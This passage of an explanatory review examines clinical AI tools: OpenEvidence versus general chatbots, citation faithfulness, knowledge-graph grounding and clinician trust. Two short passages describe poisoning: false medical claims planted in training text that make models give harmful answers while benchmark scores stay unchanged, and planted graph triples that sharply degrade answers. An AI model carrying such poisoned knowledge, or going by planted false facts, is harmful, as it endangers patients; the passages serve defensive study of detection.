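OpenEvidence also helped design the data collection, sent the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 of them, and 149 (1.2%) finished the survey. Physicians who answer an email from OpenEvidence may think better of it than those who don't. About half of the respondents had an OpenEvidence account, and they gave it a larger accuracy lead (33.8 points) than those without an account did (22.6 points). But the lead among those without an account was still substantial, and raters could not see the names of the systems.

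None of the researchers is affiliated with OpenEvidence. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance, ran it without knowing which system was which, and released the questions, answers and ratings, so outsiders can check this study more closely than the one from NYU Langone.

In a press release, OpenEvidence (2026) calls the study independent and claims that physicians chose its tool over "Every Other AI Chatbot Combined". The study supports neither claim well, because the company ran the survey and the physicians compared its tool with three other models, one at a time.

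### Tests in single specialties

Breast cancer specialists at seven German university hospitals strongly preferred a general-purpose model to two medical tools. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared treatment plans for 20 fictitious patients from ChatGPT-5 Thinking, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a German text-retrieval tool certified in the EU as a medical device. The seven specialists ranked ChatGPT first in 135 of 140 ratings. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT averaged between 4.2 and 4.4, and the other two systems averaged between 2.3 and 2.9.

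The researchers removed the citations to hide which system wrote each answer, so the specialists could not give the clinical tools credit for citing sources. ChatGPT's answers were also longer, averaging 927 words against 322 for OpenEvidence. ChatGPT took more than two and a half minutes to write each answer, while OpenEvidence took nine seconds. The specialists were not treating patients when they rated the answers, and a doctor with a patient in the room might prefer the shorter one.

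*Battle of the Bots* (Borgonovo, Matsuo and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference on 126 multiple-choice questions about bone and joint infections. Of the 15 systems tested in April 2025, OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot each answered 119 correctly, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 117. The two-question gap is not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that live access to the literature helped OpenEvidence, but their protocol barred live internet searches. OpenEvidence may still have searched its own library.

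The limits of that library matter more for diagnosis. In *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), 11 clinicians in six countries gave OpenEvidence the same ten cases in mid-2025, each stating where they worked. They rated 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate. But most of the references were from the US, and for a child with a fever in Kenya, OpenEvidence left malaria off the differential diagnosis. The clinicians were also the researchers. They tested no other model, so a general-purpose chatbot might have made the same omission. Still, checking every reference in OpenEvidence's answer would not have shown a doctor that malaria was missing.

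### Why the results disagree

Where the questions came from probably explains part of the disagreement. Clinicians at NYU Langone wrote theirs for a version of GPT, and the physicians in the other study wrote theirs for OpenEvidence. Doctors seem to use the two kinds of tool differently. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case. The most common theme in the OpenEvidence questions was treatment and side effects. One question asked what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass. A tool that searches the literature should do well on such questions, but answering them is not much like working out why a woman has been tired for five months.

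But both studies also used HealthBench, and they still disagreed. At NYU Langone, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general-purpose model. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence was ahead on accuracy by 14.1 points, though the two studies' points are in different units.

Using language models as judges doesn't fully explain this either. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers to the OpenEvidence questions, and the models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, although GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers. How the judges score may matter more. OpenEvidence's HealthBench score in the NYU Langone study fell from 74.3 in the preprint, as Freudenberg and colleagues quote it, to 62.6 in the final article. The researchers seem to have kept the same answers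 and changed the judges.

The age of the answers is another likely cause. The researchers at NYU Langone collected OpenEvidence's answers to the exam and HealthBench questions in September 2025, and those of the general-purpose models in February 2026. The other study used the version of OpenEvidence available on 15 June 2026. OpenEvidence may have changed considerably in those nine months, but it does not publish version numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how much. The real questions are a better comparison because the researchers put them to all the systems in February.

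Answer length probably matters too. In the OpenEvidence study, GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and came last on accuracy. When its answer was longer, its win difference was about zero. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's. In the breast cancer study, OpenEvidence's answers were about a third as long as ChatGPT's, and OpenEvidence lost badly. Longer answers may be more complete, but raters who judge accuracy by impression may also mistake thoroughness for correctness.

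The most likely explanation is a mixture of questions that favored one tool, different versions, and different answer lengths. The specialty studies don't settle the question, because they tested older models and mostly covered treatment or guidelines.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fairer comparison would use questions that doctors had not written for any of the competing systems. The researchers would collect all the answers in the same week and through the same kind of connection. They would recruit the raters themselves, match them to the specialty and report results for answers of similar length. They would also keep Feng and colleagues' method of showing citations to one group and hiding them from another.

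Tests of diagnosis should also use cases with a confirmed answer. In both studies of real questions, the raters used their own judgement, without a confirmed diagnosis to compare the answers with. Wolters Kluwer's complaint about the missing reference standard therefore applies equally to the study that OpenEvidence likes.

Even that test would only show which product is better. To find out whether curated sources help, researchers would have to test the same language model with and without UpToDate's text, as the graph studies did with their graphs. Outsiders can't do this with either product because they can't change the language model or turn off retrieval. In a story reposted by the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), Oermann notes that retrieval can fetch the wrong references and asks whether good content really makes the answers better.

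## Does a cited source or graph path show that the answer is supported?

A citation or graph path does not by itself show that an answer is well supported. In a 2026 test on clinical guidelines, most models attached a real quotation to nearly every claim, but the quotations covered the whole claim only a third to four-fifths of the time. Even a source that covers the whole claim may not have been used to produce the answer, and it may not apply to the patient. A hurried doctor can easily miss these problems.

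### Four checks

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. Wallat and colleagues supply a fourth, which is whether the model relied on the source. Here is how an answer about Addison disease could fail each check:

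| Check | Example of a failure | How a doctor could tell |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The model cites a guideline that nobody wrote | Look it up |
| The source contains the claim | The model cites a passage on hydrocortisone doses as evidence about dark skin | Read the passage |
| The model used the source | The model already knew that dark skin is a sign and attached a matching article afterwards | Reading won't help, but changing the source and asking again might |
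| The source applies to this patient | The passage on high potassium is correct, but a drug has raised this patient's potassium | Look at the patient's record |

Suppose a man with low sodium and high potassium takes spironolactone, a heart and blood pressure drug that can cause both. A model suggests Addison disease and cites Grossman's article, which exists and describes this pattern. Even if the model took the point from the article, the diagnosis could still be wrong, because spironolactone may be causing the results and the man may only need a different drug.

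### How often the source contains the claim

Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and other Stanford researchers built SourceCheckup to measure how well cited sources support medical answers, and published it in *Nature Communications* in 2025. The program generates medical questions, splits each answer into statements and has GPT-4 judge whether any of the cited sources supports each statement. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

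Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an earlier account by the same researchers, gives results for five models on 1,200 questions. GPT-4 with web search did best, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. It did worst on questions from a Reddit forum, where the sources fully supported only 30% of its answers.

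Some of the failures were subtle. In one, the model recommended a starting shock of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. It linked to a real page about defibrillators, but the page covered only biphasic ones, which send current in both directions.

Those models are now old. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested fourteen models, including several from 2026, on 222 synthetic questions about heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They gave each model the relevant sections of four American guidelines and told it to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked that each quotation was in the guideline, and a language model judged whether the quotations covered every point of the claim. They then searched the sections the model had read for any missing evidence.

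| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotations fully cover | Claims covered after the further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

Only two of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims had quotations that supported no part of them. When a quotation didn't fully support a claim, the claim usually contained a detail that the quotation lacked. For example, Claude advised a pregnant woman to take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to lower her risk of preeclampsia, but the quotation gave the dose and the purpose without the starting week. Claude's longer sentences explain part of its low score, but it also scored below GPT-5.4 on claims of similar length.

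The last column suggests that the claims were mostly sound but the quotations were too short. This is fixable, and telling the models to quote support for every point improved most of them. Short quotations are still a problem for a doctor who wants to save time, because the missing detail may change the prescription. The test was also favourable to the models, because Zhang and colleagues wrote questions that the guidelines could answer.

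Models do much worse when they cite papers without being given any. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to answer 40 medical questions with references in several standard formats. Some references matched no paper. Of the papers that did match, between 45% and 53% did not support the claim. The researchers checked claims only against titles and abstracts, so the full text may support some of the claims they counted as unsupported.

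People also cite papers that don't support their claims. Jin and colleagues' checking program flagged about 5% of roughly 57,000 cited statements from clinical guidelines as contradicting their source. Two annotators reviewed 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed 32 as errors. A footnote in a guideline therefore doesn't guarantee that the claim is correct, though guideline panels probably miscite sources far less often than models that cite from memory.

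### Whether the model used the source

Researchers can test whether a model relied on a source by changing the source and checking whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave small open models passages from which to answer general questions. They then replaced a fact in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked again. A model that gave the false fact had used the passage, and one that repeated the original had answered from memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. The four larger models cited a source for 89–100% of those claims, about as often as for claims taken from the passage.

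Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether copying words from a model's answer into another document, without changing the facts there, would change which document the model cited. A 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there. This happened for 14% of claims on that set of questions and for 3% to 15% on three others. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

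Neither study covers medicine or large current models, so the rates may not carry over to a tool a doctor would use. How the model arrived at a claim may also not matter to a doctor. If Grossman's article supports the claim about dark skin, the GP has good evidence for it either way.

Whether a model answers from the graph or only cites it afterwards matters more when the source changes. One correction to a curated graph fixes every tool that uses it only if those tools answer from the graph. A model that answers from memory and then cites the graph may keep giving the old answer after the graph is corrected, beside a citation that contradicts it.

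### What an automatic faithfulness score measures

Few hospitals could pay doctors to check every citation, so evaluators use software. The usual faithfulness score is the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved material supports. Take this invented answer, for which the software retrieved only Grossman's article:

> High potassium is typical of Addison disease. Darkened skin is a sign of it. This patient has Addison disease.

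The article supports the two general statements, so the answer scores two out of three. The third statement is this patient's diagnosis, which is what the GP asked for, and no article can contain it. If the model had left out the diagnosis and kept the textbook facts, it would have scored 100%. An answer that attributed the woman's symptoms to heart failure could also score well by citing true facts about fatigue and low sodium.

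A judge can avoid penalising the diagnosis by accepting reasonable inferences, but then the score depends on how readily the judge accepts them. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians and GPT-5.5 judged 300 cited claims and agreed on 91% of them. They differed mainly on claims that needed one step of medical reasoning. For example, a source might advise against a drug if a measure of kidney function is below 30, and the model being judged might conclude that a patient with a value of 72 needs no change of dose. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%.

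The strictness of the standard can also greatly change the score. Claude Opus 5 scored 37% in the guideline test, but would have scored 98% if partial support had counted. A hospital therefore learns very little from an advertised faithfulness score of 98% unless the company also explains what it counted as support.

The models used as judges also make mistakes. On five collections of biomedical claims, the large models that Jin and colleagues tested agreed with the reference labels 72–74% of the time on average. Some of the disagreements were due to problems with the labels. Two annotators reviewed samples of the errors made by the researchers' own small checkers and found that about 70% involved a defensible verdict or a badly written claim.

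Scores of this kind also can't show whether the model used the source. Abbas and colleagues found that standard checking programs were no better than chance at distinguishing claims the model made from memory from those it based on the passages. They blame the method, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument is good in general but doesn't fully explain their result. The altered passages gave a different date from the answer, which a careful reader would have noticed, so the programs must also have been poor at detecting contradictions.

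### A study that kept the measures apart

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, measured citations and accuracy separately on a diagnostic task. Epilepsy surgeons need to know where in the brain seizures start, and a description of the seizure gives clues. The researchers gave seven open models 1,268 short descriptions, such as clonic jerks of the right arm, and asked which of seven brain regions the seizure started in. The correct answers came from published cases in which surgery had stopped the seizures.

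The researchers recorded how often a model supplied a source and how often a supplied source matched the bibliography of the case database. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all answers with a matching source. The F-scores come from a prompt that asked for reasoning and a source.

| Model | Answers with a source | Sources that matched | All answers with a matching source | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
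| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 43% | 43% | 52 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 48% | 48% | 51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79% | 3% | 2% | 49 |
| Med42-v2-8B | 22% | 93% | 20% | 49 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 13% | 93% | 12% | 44 |

Gemma and Med42 were about equally accurate, but nearly all of Med42's sources matched the bibliography and hardly any of Gemma's did. OpenBioLLM's sources matched about as often as Med42's, but it gave a source for only one answer in eight and was the least accurate model in the table, so neither accuracy nor the share of matching sources is enough to compare the models. A match also shows only that the source is in the bibliography, because the researchers did not check whether it supported the answer.

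The study also tested retrieval by adding the three most similarly worded cases in the database, with their answers, to the prompt. Most models scored higher with these cases, and the best reached 55.1. But a simple program that matched words and copied the answer of the most similar cases, with no language model, scored 55.7.

The many near-copies in the database explain part of this. The researchers found 154 groups of identical descriptions, covering 471 of the 1,268 cases, so the program could often retrieve an example with the same description as the case it was diagnosing. When they prevented identical descriptions from serving as examples for one another, its score fell to 50.4. When they did the same for cases from the same publication, it fell to 49.0, lower than the best models scored without retrieval.

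Yuan and colleagues did not rerun the language models on the stricter split, so how much of their gain would remain is unknown. The study retrieved labelled cases rather than graph facts, but some of the graph studies described earlier have the same overlap. Yuan and colleagues also measured faithfulness by how well an answer agreed with the retrieved cases, so a model that copied a wrong answer from a similar case would score well.

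### When the evidence contradicts what the model knows

Earlier studies showed that retrieved facts can correct a model or mislead it. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations using 920 pairs of documents, each pair giving opposite answers to a yes-or-no health question, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Each model answered from memory and then with the correct document, the wrong one, or both.

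| Model | No document | Correct document | Wrong document | Both, correct first | Both, wrong first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 98% | 65% | 95% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80% | 96% | 42% | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 70% | 38% | 60% | 54% |
| Meditron3 8B | 82% | 91% | 61% | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4o's score rose from 78% to almost perfect when it was given a correct document, which strongly supports using good sources. With a wrong document, its score fell by 13 points and GPT-4.1 mini's fell by 38. The prompt told the models to answer from the document, so some of that loss came from following instructions. Meditron3, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on medical text, was much less affected by the wrong document than the original. GPT-4o also scored 13 points lower when the wrong document came first, so the order in which a system lists its evidence can change the answer.

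A language model can base its answer on evidence that a doctor would reject. For *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment names in real clinical trials with made-up words, unrelated drugs, ordinary objects or poisons. They then asked nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, how well the treatments worked. The models often answered that they were uncertain when they weren't given the trials, but when given the altered trials, they mostly reported benefits for substitutes such as mustard gas or a bowling ball as if these were the original treatments. Prompting the models to be sceptical helped only slightly.

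Models sometimes keep their own answer when the retrieved text contradicts it. In the experiment with altered dates, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its own answer 5% of the time when the false date was two to five years off, and 16% of the time when it was more than a century off. Models probably keep a well-known date more often than a trial result they learned less well. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models dropped their own answer for the retrieved text about 60% of the time. In its own experiment, which substituted whole sections of a knowledge graph, the average score was only 0.07 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) than with no graph facts, and two of the six models scored no lower.

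How much a model should defer to a source depends on which of them is right. A doctor wants the model to follow a graph that experts have just corrected, but to object if the graph contains a false triple. The most useful response is probably to report the disagreement. The largest Qwen model did this in about a quarter of cases, giving both the date in the passage and the one it remembered, and noting that the passage seemed wrong. A system could also run the model with and without the graph and alert the doctor whenever the two diagnoses differ.

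### Why a true path can fail to justify a diagnosis

A graph path can be correct at every link and still be poor evidence for the diagnosis, because the same finding has true paths to many other diseases. In the earlier worked example, high potassium was linked to 25 of 1,000 diseases, so "High potassium → found in → Addison disease" is one of 25 true paths from that finding.

To justify a diagnosis, a doctor has to compare it with its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region has 100 people with Addison disease and 5,000 with advanced kidney failure:

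| | Addison disease | Kidney failure |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 5,000 |
| With high potassium | 60 (60%) | 1,500 (30%) |
| With high potassium and darkened skin | 54 (90% of those) | 30 (2% of those) |

A patient with high potassium and no other information is 25 times as likely to have kidney failure as Addison disease, even though high potassium is twice as common among patients with Addison disease. A graph path that displayed how often Addison disease causes high potassium would look convincing despite those odds. Once the doctor sees darkened skin, Addison disease becomes the more likely of the two, by 54 patients to 30. The two findings favor Addison disease because kidney failure rarely produces both, and no path from the patient to Addison disease contains that fact.

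A tool could help by showing competing diagnoses alongside the chosen one, for example by listing the other diseases that share each finding and marking the findings they don't explain. This would add only a little text to the Addison triples in most of the systems described so far, but the graph would also need finding frequencies and disease prevalence, which many graphs leave out.

### Using a graph to check finished answers

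A graph can check a model's answer afterwards instead of supplying facts beforehand. Alber and colleagues (2025) tried this as a defence against tampering. They planted false medical claims in the text used to train language models, which made the models more likely to give harmful answers but did not change their scores on standard tests. They then compared the models' output with the relations in a biomedical graph. According to NYU Langone, where the researchers work, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation and can run on ordinary computers.

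*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the checker's F-score as 85.7%. Together with the 91.9%, that implies that about one alarm in five was false. That rate could be acceptable if the checker catches dangerous advice, but doctors who see many false alarms tend to start ignoring the alarms. This kind of checker is also better suited to general claims than to diagnoses. It can flag the statement that low potassium is typical of Addison disease, because the graph contains the opposite, but it has nothing to compare with the statement that this woman has Addison disease.

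*VeriLLMed* checks a model's diagnostic reasoning by turning its explanation into a path, matching the concepts to a biomedical graph and looking for three kinds of error. In a missing error, the model leaves out a concept it needed to reach the right answer or rule out the others. In a relation error, it joins two concepts in a medically invalid way. In a branch error, its reasoning enters a part of the graph from which it cannot reach the correct diagnosis.

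Branch errors are closest to the problem with high potassium, where each step may be true and the path still leads to the wrong disease. To find them, the tool needs the correct diagnosis, which it takes from the answer key of 530 exam questions. That suits its purpose of helping developers who lack medical training find patterns in a model's mistakes. But a GP has no answer key for a new patient, so the tool could not find branch errors in that patient's diagnosis.

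Any checker also depends on the graph being right, and people can corrupt graphs as well as training data. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* cites earlier work in which planted triples cut one question-answering system's score by nearly half. A hospital that used the same graph to produce and check answers would miss a planted triple, because it would support the false answer both times. Checking against a separately maintained source would work better.

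## Do clinicians trust and use graph-grounded tools more?

Clinicians who try graph-grounded tools mostly say they trust them, but nobody seems to have tested whether the graph is the reason. No published trial appears to have had clinicians diagnose patients using the same language model with and without a graph, and no published records seem to show doctors using such a tool in ordinary clinics. The existing studies are small, and most compare a graph-grounded tool with no tool, a weaker model or an interface that is harder to use.

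There is reason to expect a graph to help. Xu and colleagues report that physicians' scepticism about language models often comes from being unable to see how a model gathered the evidence for its diagnosis. A graph-grounded tool can at least show which facts it retrieved.

### Ten clinicians and a rare hormone disorder

*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Clinical Decision Support* (Saidu and Wall, 2026) describes the study closest to the question. Ten clinicians tried to diagnose pseudohypoparathyroidism (PHP), a rare disorder in which the body responds poorly to the hormone that controls blood calcium. Low calcium can cause muscle spasms and seizures, so doctors sometimes mistake PHP for epilepsy.

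The researchers built a graph by hand from textbooks, guidelines and papers. It had 160 concepts and 252 relations, nearly all about PHP and epilepsy. Software retrieved triples from the graph and passed them to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with instructions to answer only from those triples and to say when they didn't contain the answer.

All but one of the clinicians were general practitioners, and nine had only one to three years of experience. An interviewer played the patient and supplied test results on request. Each clinician worked through three cases without the tool, then the same three with it.

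| Case | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 34 with low calcium and abnormal hormone levels (PHP type 1A) | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10, one of whom named the subtype |
| Girl of 9 with short stature, short fingers and normal blood tests (pseudo-PHP, a variant without the hormone problem) | None | 4 of 10, and 2 more said PHP |
| Woman of 55 with severe malaria (not in the graph) | 4 of 10 | Three tried the tool and found it unhelpful |

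These gains are large, but they are little evidence of what grounding contributed. The clinicians had already met each patient once, so some of the improvement may come from extra time to think. No group used GPT-4o-mini without the graph, and the model might have suggested PHP anyway. The graph also gave away much of the answer, because the tool covered only PHP and epilepsy. A GP with a real patient would have to suspect one of those diseases before knowing to use it.

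Confidence rose for seven clinicians on the first case and six on the second, and fell for one on each. It also rose slightly for two clinicians on the malaria case, although the tool had given them no useful information. They said they felt validated in what they already knew. So a rise in confidence doesn't show that the tool's facts helped.

Six of the ten clinicians said they trusted the tool's suggestions mostly or completely, and seven rated them accurate. They didn't rate the same model without the graph, so we can't tell whether six out of ten is high. Saidu and Wall also conclude that trust grew when the tool responded that it didn't know something. This is plausible, but they report no separate trust ratings for those cases.

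In three of the 20 uses on the two PHP cases, the tool gave no usable help and returned a message like "This information is not contained in my knowledge base". The researchers recorded no misleading answers in those 20 uses. But seven of the 20 attempts ended without a diagnosis of PHP or its variant, so in at least four of them the clinician had usable answers and still didn't reach the diagnosis. This was partly because the tool gave information only when asked, and clinicians who didn't know the right terms sometimes failed to get facts that were in the graph.

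Before clinicians used the tool, the researchers tested it on ten questions with known answers. It averaged 0.98 out of 1 for correctness but only 0.71 for faithfulness. One answer was completely correct but scored zero for faithfulness because the software had retrieved none of the relevant facts. GPT-4o-mini had presumably answered from what it learned in training, despite its instructions. A clinician who trusted that answer because it seemed to come from a curated graph would have been mistaken about its source.

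### Confident clinicians didn't use it

The study's malaria case is the most informative about use of the tool. Seven of the ten clinicians, relieved to see a familiar illness and confident in their own assessment, chose not to open it (elsewhere the paper gives the number as eight). Yet only four of the ten diagnosed malaria, so at least three of the seven who declined help were wrong. Others suspected sepsis, pneumonia or metabolic acidosis, which were reasonable guesses from the findings, but several clinicians had forgotten to ask for a malaria test.

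The tool couldn't have helped them, because malaria wasn't in its graph. But if doctors ask for help only when they feel unsure, an optional tool will miss their confident mistakes, however good its evidence is. A GP who is sure that a tired patient is depressed has no reason to look up Addison disease.

Most participants said they would consider such a tool for rare or complex cases, but not for emergencies or routine ones. Some saw more value in it for teaching than for diagnosis. Several wanted accuracy tracking or clinical trials before full adoption, like the physicians in the AMA survey who put validation first. They also complained about the amount of information. The tool's users finished the two PHP cases an average of about two and a quarter minutes faster than they had without it, but they may have been faster only because they were seeing the same patients a second time.

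### Twelve physicians and a better interface

DiagLink, the graph system that lets physicians add knowledge as they work, had a more careful test. Zhou and colleagues recruited 12 physicians and 12 people who played patients from scripts, using practice cases from the website of the UK physicians' membership exam. Each physician saw three patients with different cases, using a different version of the system for each.

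All three versions used GPT-4.1 and PrimeKG. In the version with separate tools, the physician questioned the patient by text chat, looked up one concept at a time in a graph viewer and could ask the model for advice in another window. With DiagLink, a chatbot took the patient's history first. The physician then saw a summary, three suggested diagnoses, and the graph facts linking them to the symptoms. The third version was DiagLink with the suggestions hidden until the physician chose to see them.

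| | Separate tools | DiagLink | DiagLink, suggestions hidden at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Correct diagnosis in the first three | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Average time | 18.6 minutes | 7.8 minutes | 9.8 minutes |

The difference between seven and nine correct cases could easily be chance. Even if the nine cases diagnosed correctly with DiagLink included all seven diagnosed correctly without it, a standard test for paired results would give a p-value of 0.5. The time saving is much larger, but is probably due in large part to the chatbot, which had done the questioning before the physician arrived. Physicians had a limit of 20 minutes, and with the separate tools they used nearly all of it.

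The model and graph were the same throughout, so this is a test of the interface. It shows that a physician may get through a case much faster when software puts the history, suggestions and evidence on one screen. Every physician had access to the graph facts, so the test can't show whether those facts made any difference.

The physicians also rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted each of DiagLink's suggested diagnoses. Expert reviewers judged 17 of the 36 suggestions correct, counting acceptable alternatives. Trust averaged 81 for those and 30 for the 19 incorrect ones. This is encouraging, because relying on a tool appropriately depends on trusting its correct suggestions more than its incorrect ones.

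However, DiagLink showed its estimate of each diagnosis's likelihood as a bar. Those estimates averaged 67 for correct diagnoses and 36 for incorrect ones, so physicians could have done fairly well by trusting the long bars. The gap in their trust was wider than the gap in the estimates (51 points against 31), which suggests that they added some judgement of their own, though they might also have exaggerated the difference the bars showed. They also gave the ratings after the consultation, so a high score may have meant only that the suggestion matched their own diagnosis. They didn't rate their trust in the separate tools, so the study doesn't show whether DiagLink raised trust.

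The averages don't show how one case went wrong. A woman had scarred lungs from nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic she had taken every night for a long time to prevent urinary infections, but she couldn't remember its name. DiagLink suggested three other causes of lung scarring, and the physician submitted the same three. The system had also recommended identifying the antibiotic, which the experts who reviewed the case thought would have led to the right answer.

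Physicians found DiagLink much less demanding than the separate tools. Their average workload was 6.8 on a 20-point scale, compared with 12.5. One expert interviewed said "I rarely use GPT in my daily work", because he couldn't rely on diagnoses without enough justification or on knowledge that came only from the model's parameters. He thought a graph that experts keep checking would make him more willing to use such tools. But this is one doctor's opinion, given to the people who built the system. The experts also said they already use UpToDate, and text from an edited reference work would also answer his objection.

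### Clinicians rating answers

Other researchers have asked clinicians to judge written answers with and without a graph. This removes the effect of the interface, but the clinicians don't have to diagnose anyone.

Ahmed and colleagues came closest to a clean comparison. Three neurologists rated GPT-4.1's answers to the neuromuscular scenarios without being told which answers had used the graph. The graph raised the average verifiability rating, on a five-point scale, by 1.65 points for a senior neurologist, 1.30 for a specialist in these diseases and 0.67 for a first-year trainee. The two senior raters also found the graph answers significantly more useful for deciding what to do. None of the three rated the graph answers significantly higher for safety or completeness.

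The verifiability result was close to guaranteed, because raters scored whether they could trace claims to published sources, and only the graph answers carried checkable PubMed numbers. Those numbers would also have made it easy to guess which answers came from the graph. The specialist had helped write the scenarios, though she rated only 11 answers. Nobody asked the neurologists to rate the answers produced with text passages, so the study doesn't show whether they would have liked well-cited text as much.

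The trainee marked the graph answers down for citing facts that any experienced neurologist knows, such as the antibodies found in myasthenia gravis. Ahmed and colleagues infer that citations help most when the reader is a GP who has never seen the disease. That sounds right, but no GPs took part in the study.

Wang, Vinh and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction*, report a much more one-sided preference. They used paths from PrimeKG to train a small Llama model to predict, from the diagnosis codes of one hospital visit, whether a patient would have a given disease at the next. A medical professor and an MD/PhD student compared its explanations with the untrained model's on 115 cases. The evaluators preferred the graph-guided explanations in 97% of cases for clarity, 95% for relevance and 98% for correctness.

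The untrained model was a weak baseline. It predicted correctly 47% of the time, against 85% for the model trained with the graph, and the raters could see the true outcome, so they would naturally prefer the explanation that reached it. The researchers also trained a version without the graph, which was right 86% of the time. Having clinicians compare explanations from the two trained versions would have revealed much more about what the graph adds.

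Two other studies compared more similar systems. Gao and colleagues report that evaluators found GPT-3.5's reasoning significantly closer to human reasoning when the model had graph paths. In *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, three clinicians rated answers to 250 questions about recovery after surgery without knowing which system wrote each answer. They judged 96.8% of answers accurate when Gemini 2.5 Flash had both text and a graph, 94.8% when it had only text, and 56% when it had only the graph. These answers were not diagnoses, but a doctor who got that many inaccurate answers from a graph-only tool would probably stop using it.

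Preferences are also an uncertain guide to trust. *MedArena* (2026) describes a website where clinicians type in their own questions and choose between two models' answers. When they explained their choices, they mentioned depth, detail and clear presentation more often than factual accuracy. Clinicians may therefore prefer an answer with a list of triples under it because it looks detailed, even if they don't check the list.

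### When a language model plays the user

*Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain in trust, but it did not measure that gain in people. The paper describes a graph-grounded system for traditional Chinese medicine, which sorts patients' symptoms into patterns called syndromes. It reports that showing the graph improved trust with an effect size of 1.82, where 0.8 counts as large.

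Gemini 3 Flash played the patient in 30 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each consultation from the patient's point of view. No clinician or patient gave a rating. The effect size is easy to misread because it divides the average difference by how much the differences varied from case to case, so a model that scores consistently can produce a large value from a small change. The simulated patient's average trust score rose from 2.1 to 2.7 out of 5 with the graph, still below the midpoint. The researchers say a controlled study with practitioners is still needed.

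Ahmed and colleagues also found direct evidence that language models are poor substitutes for clinicians in judging trust. They had three models rate the answers for verifiability. The models gave 4.59 out of 5 to answers produced with the graph and 4.34 to answers produced without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The neurologists had noticed the missing citations, but the models seemed to be scoring whether the text sounded well referenced. When the researchers gave the models a report on which citations really existed, the score for answers without the graph fell to 1.38. A model's rating of trust can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the information it is given.

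### Use in real clinics

Most graph-grounded tools are still prototypes. *GraphRAG-Enabled Local Large Language Model for Gestational Diabetes Mellitus* describes a tool for diabetes in pregnancy that has had no field validation. *Augmenting large language models with clinical knowledge graph*, about a system that advises on fluids around surgery, says that real-world validation is still needed. The review *Recent Advances in Leveraging AI for Scalable and Extensible Biomedical Knowledge Management* mentions a graph-based system for stomach cancer that agreed with specialist teams' treatment decisions 93% of the time. But that study looked back at past patients, so the agreement doesn't show that clinicians used the system to make decisions.

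Surveys don't show whether clinicians trust or use graph-grounded tools more. The AMA asked physicians whether they use AI for diagnosis, but not what the AI draws on. The widely used tools that cite sources, such as OpenEvidence, retrieve text. Their popularity suggests that doctors will adopt a tool that shows its sources even if those sources aren't in a graph.

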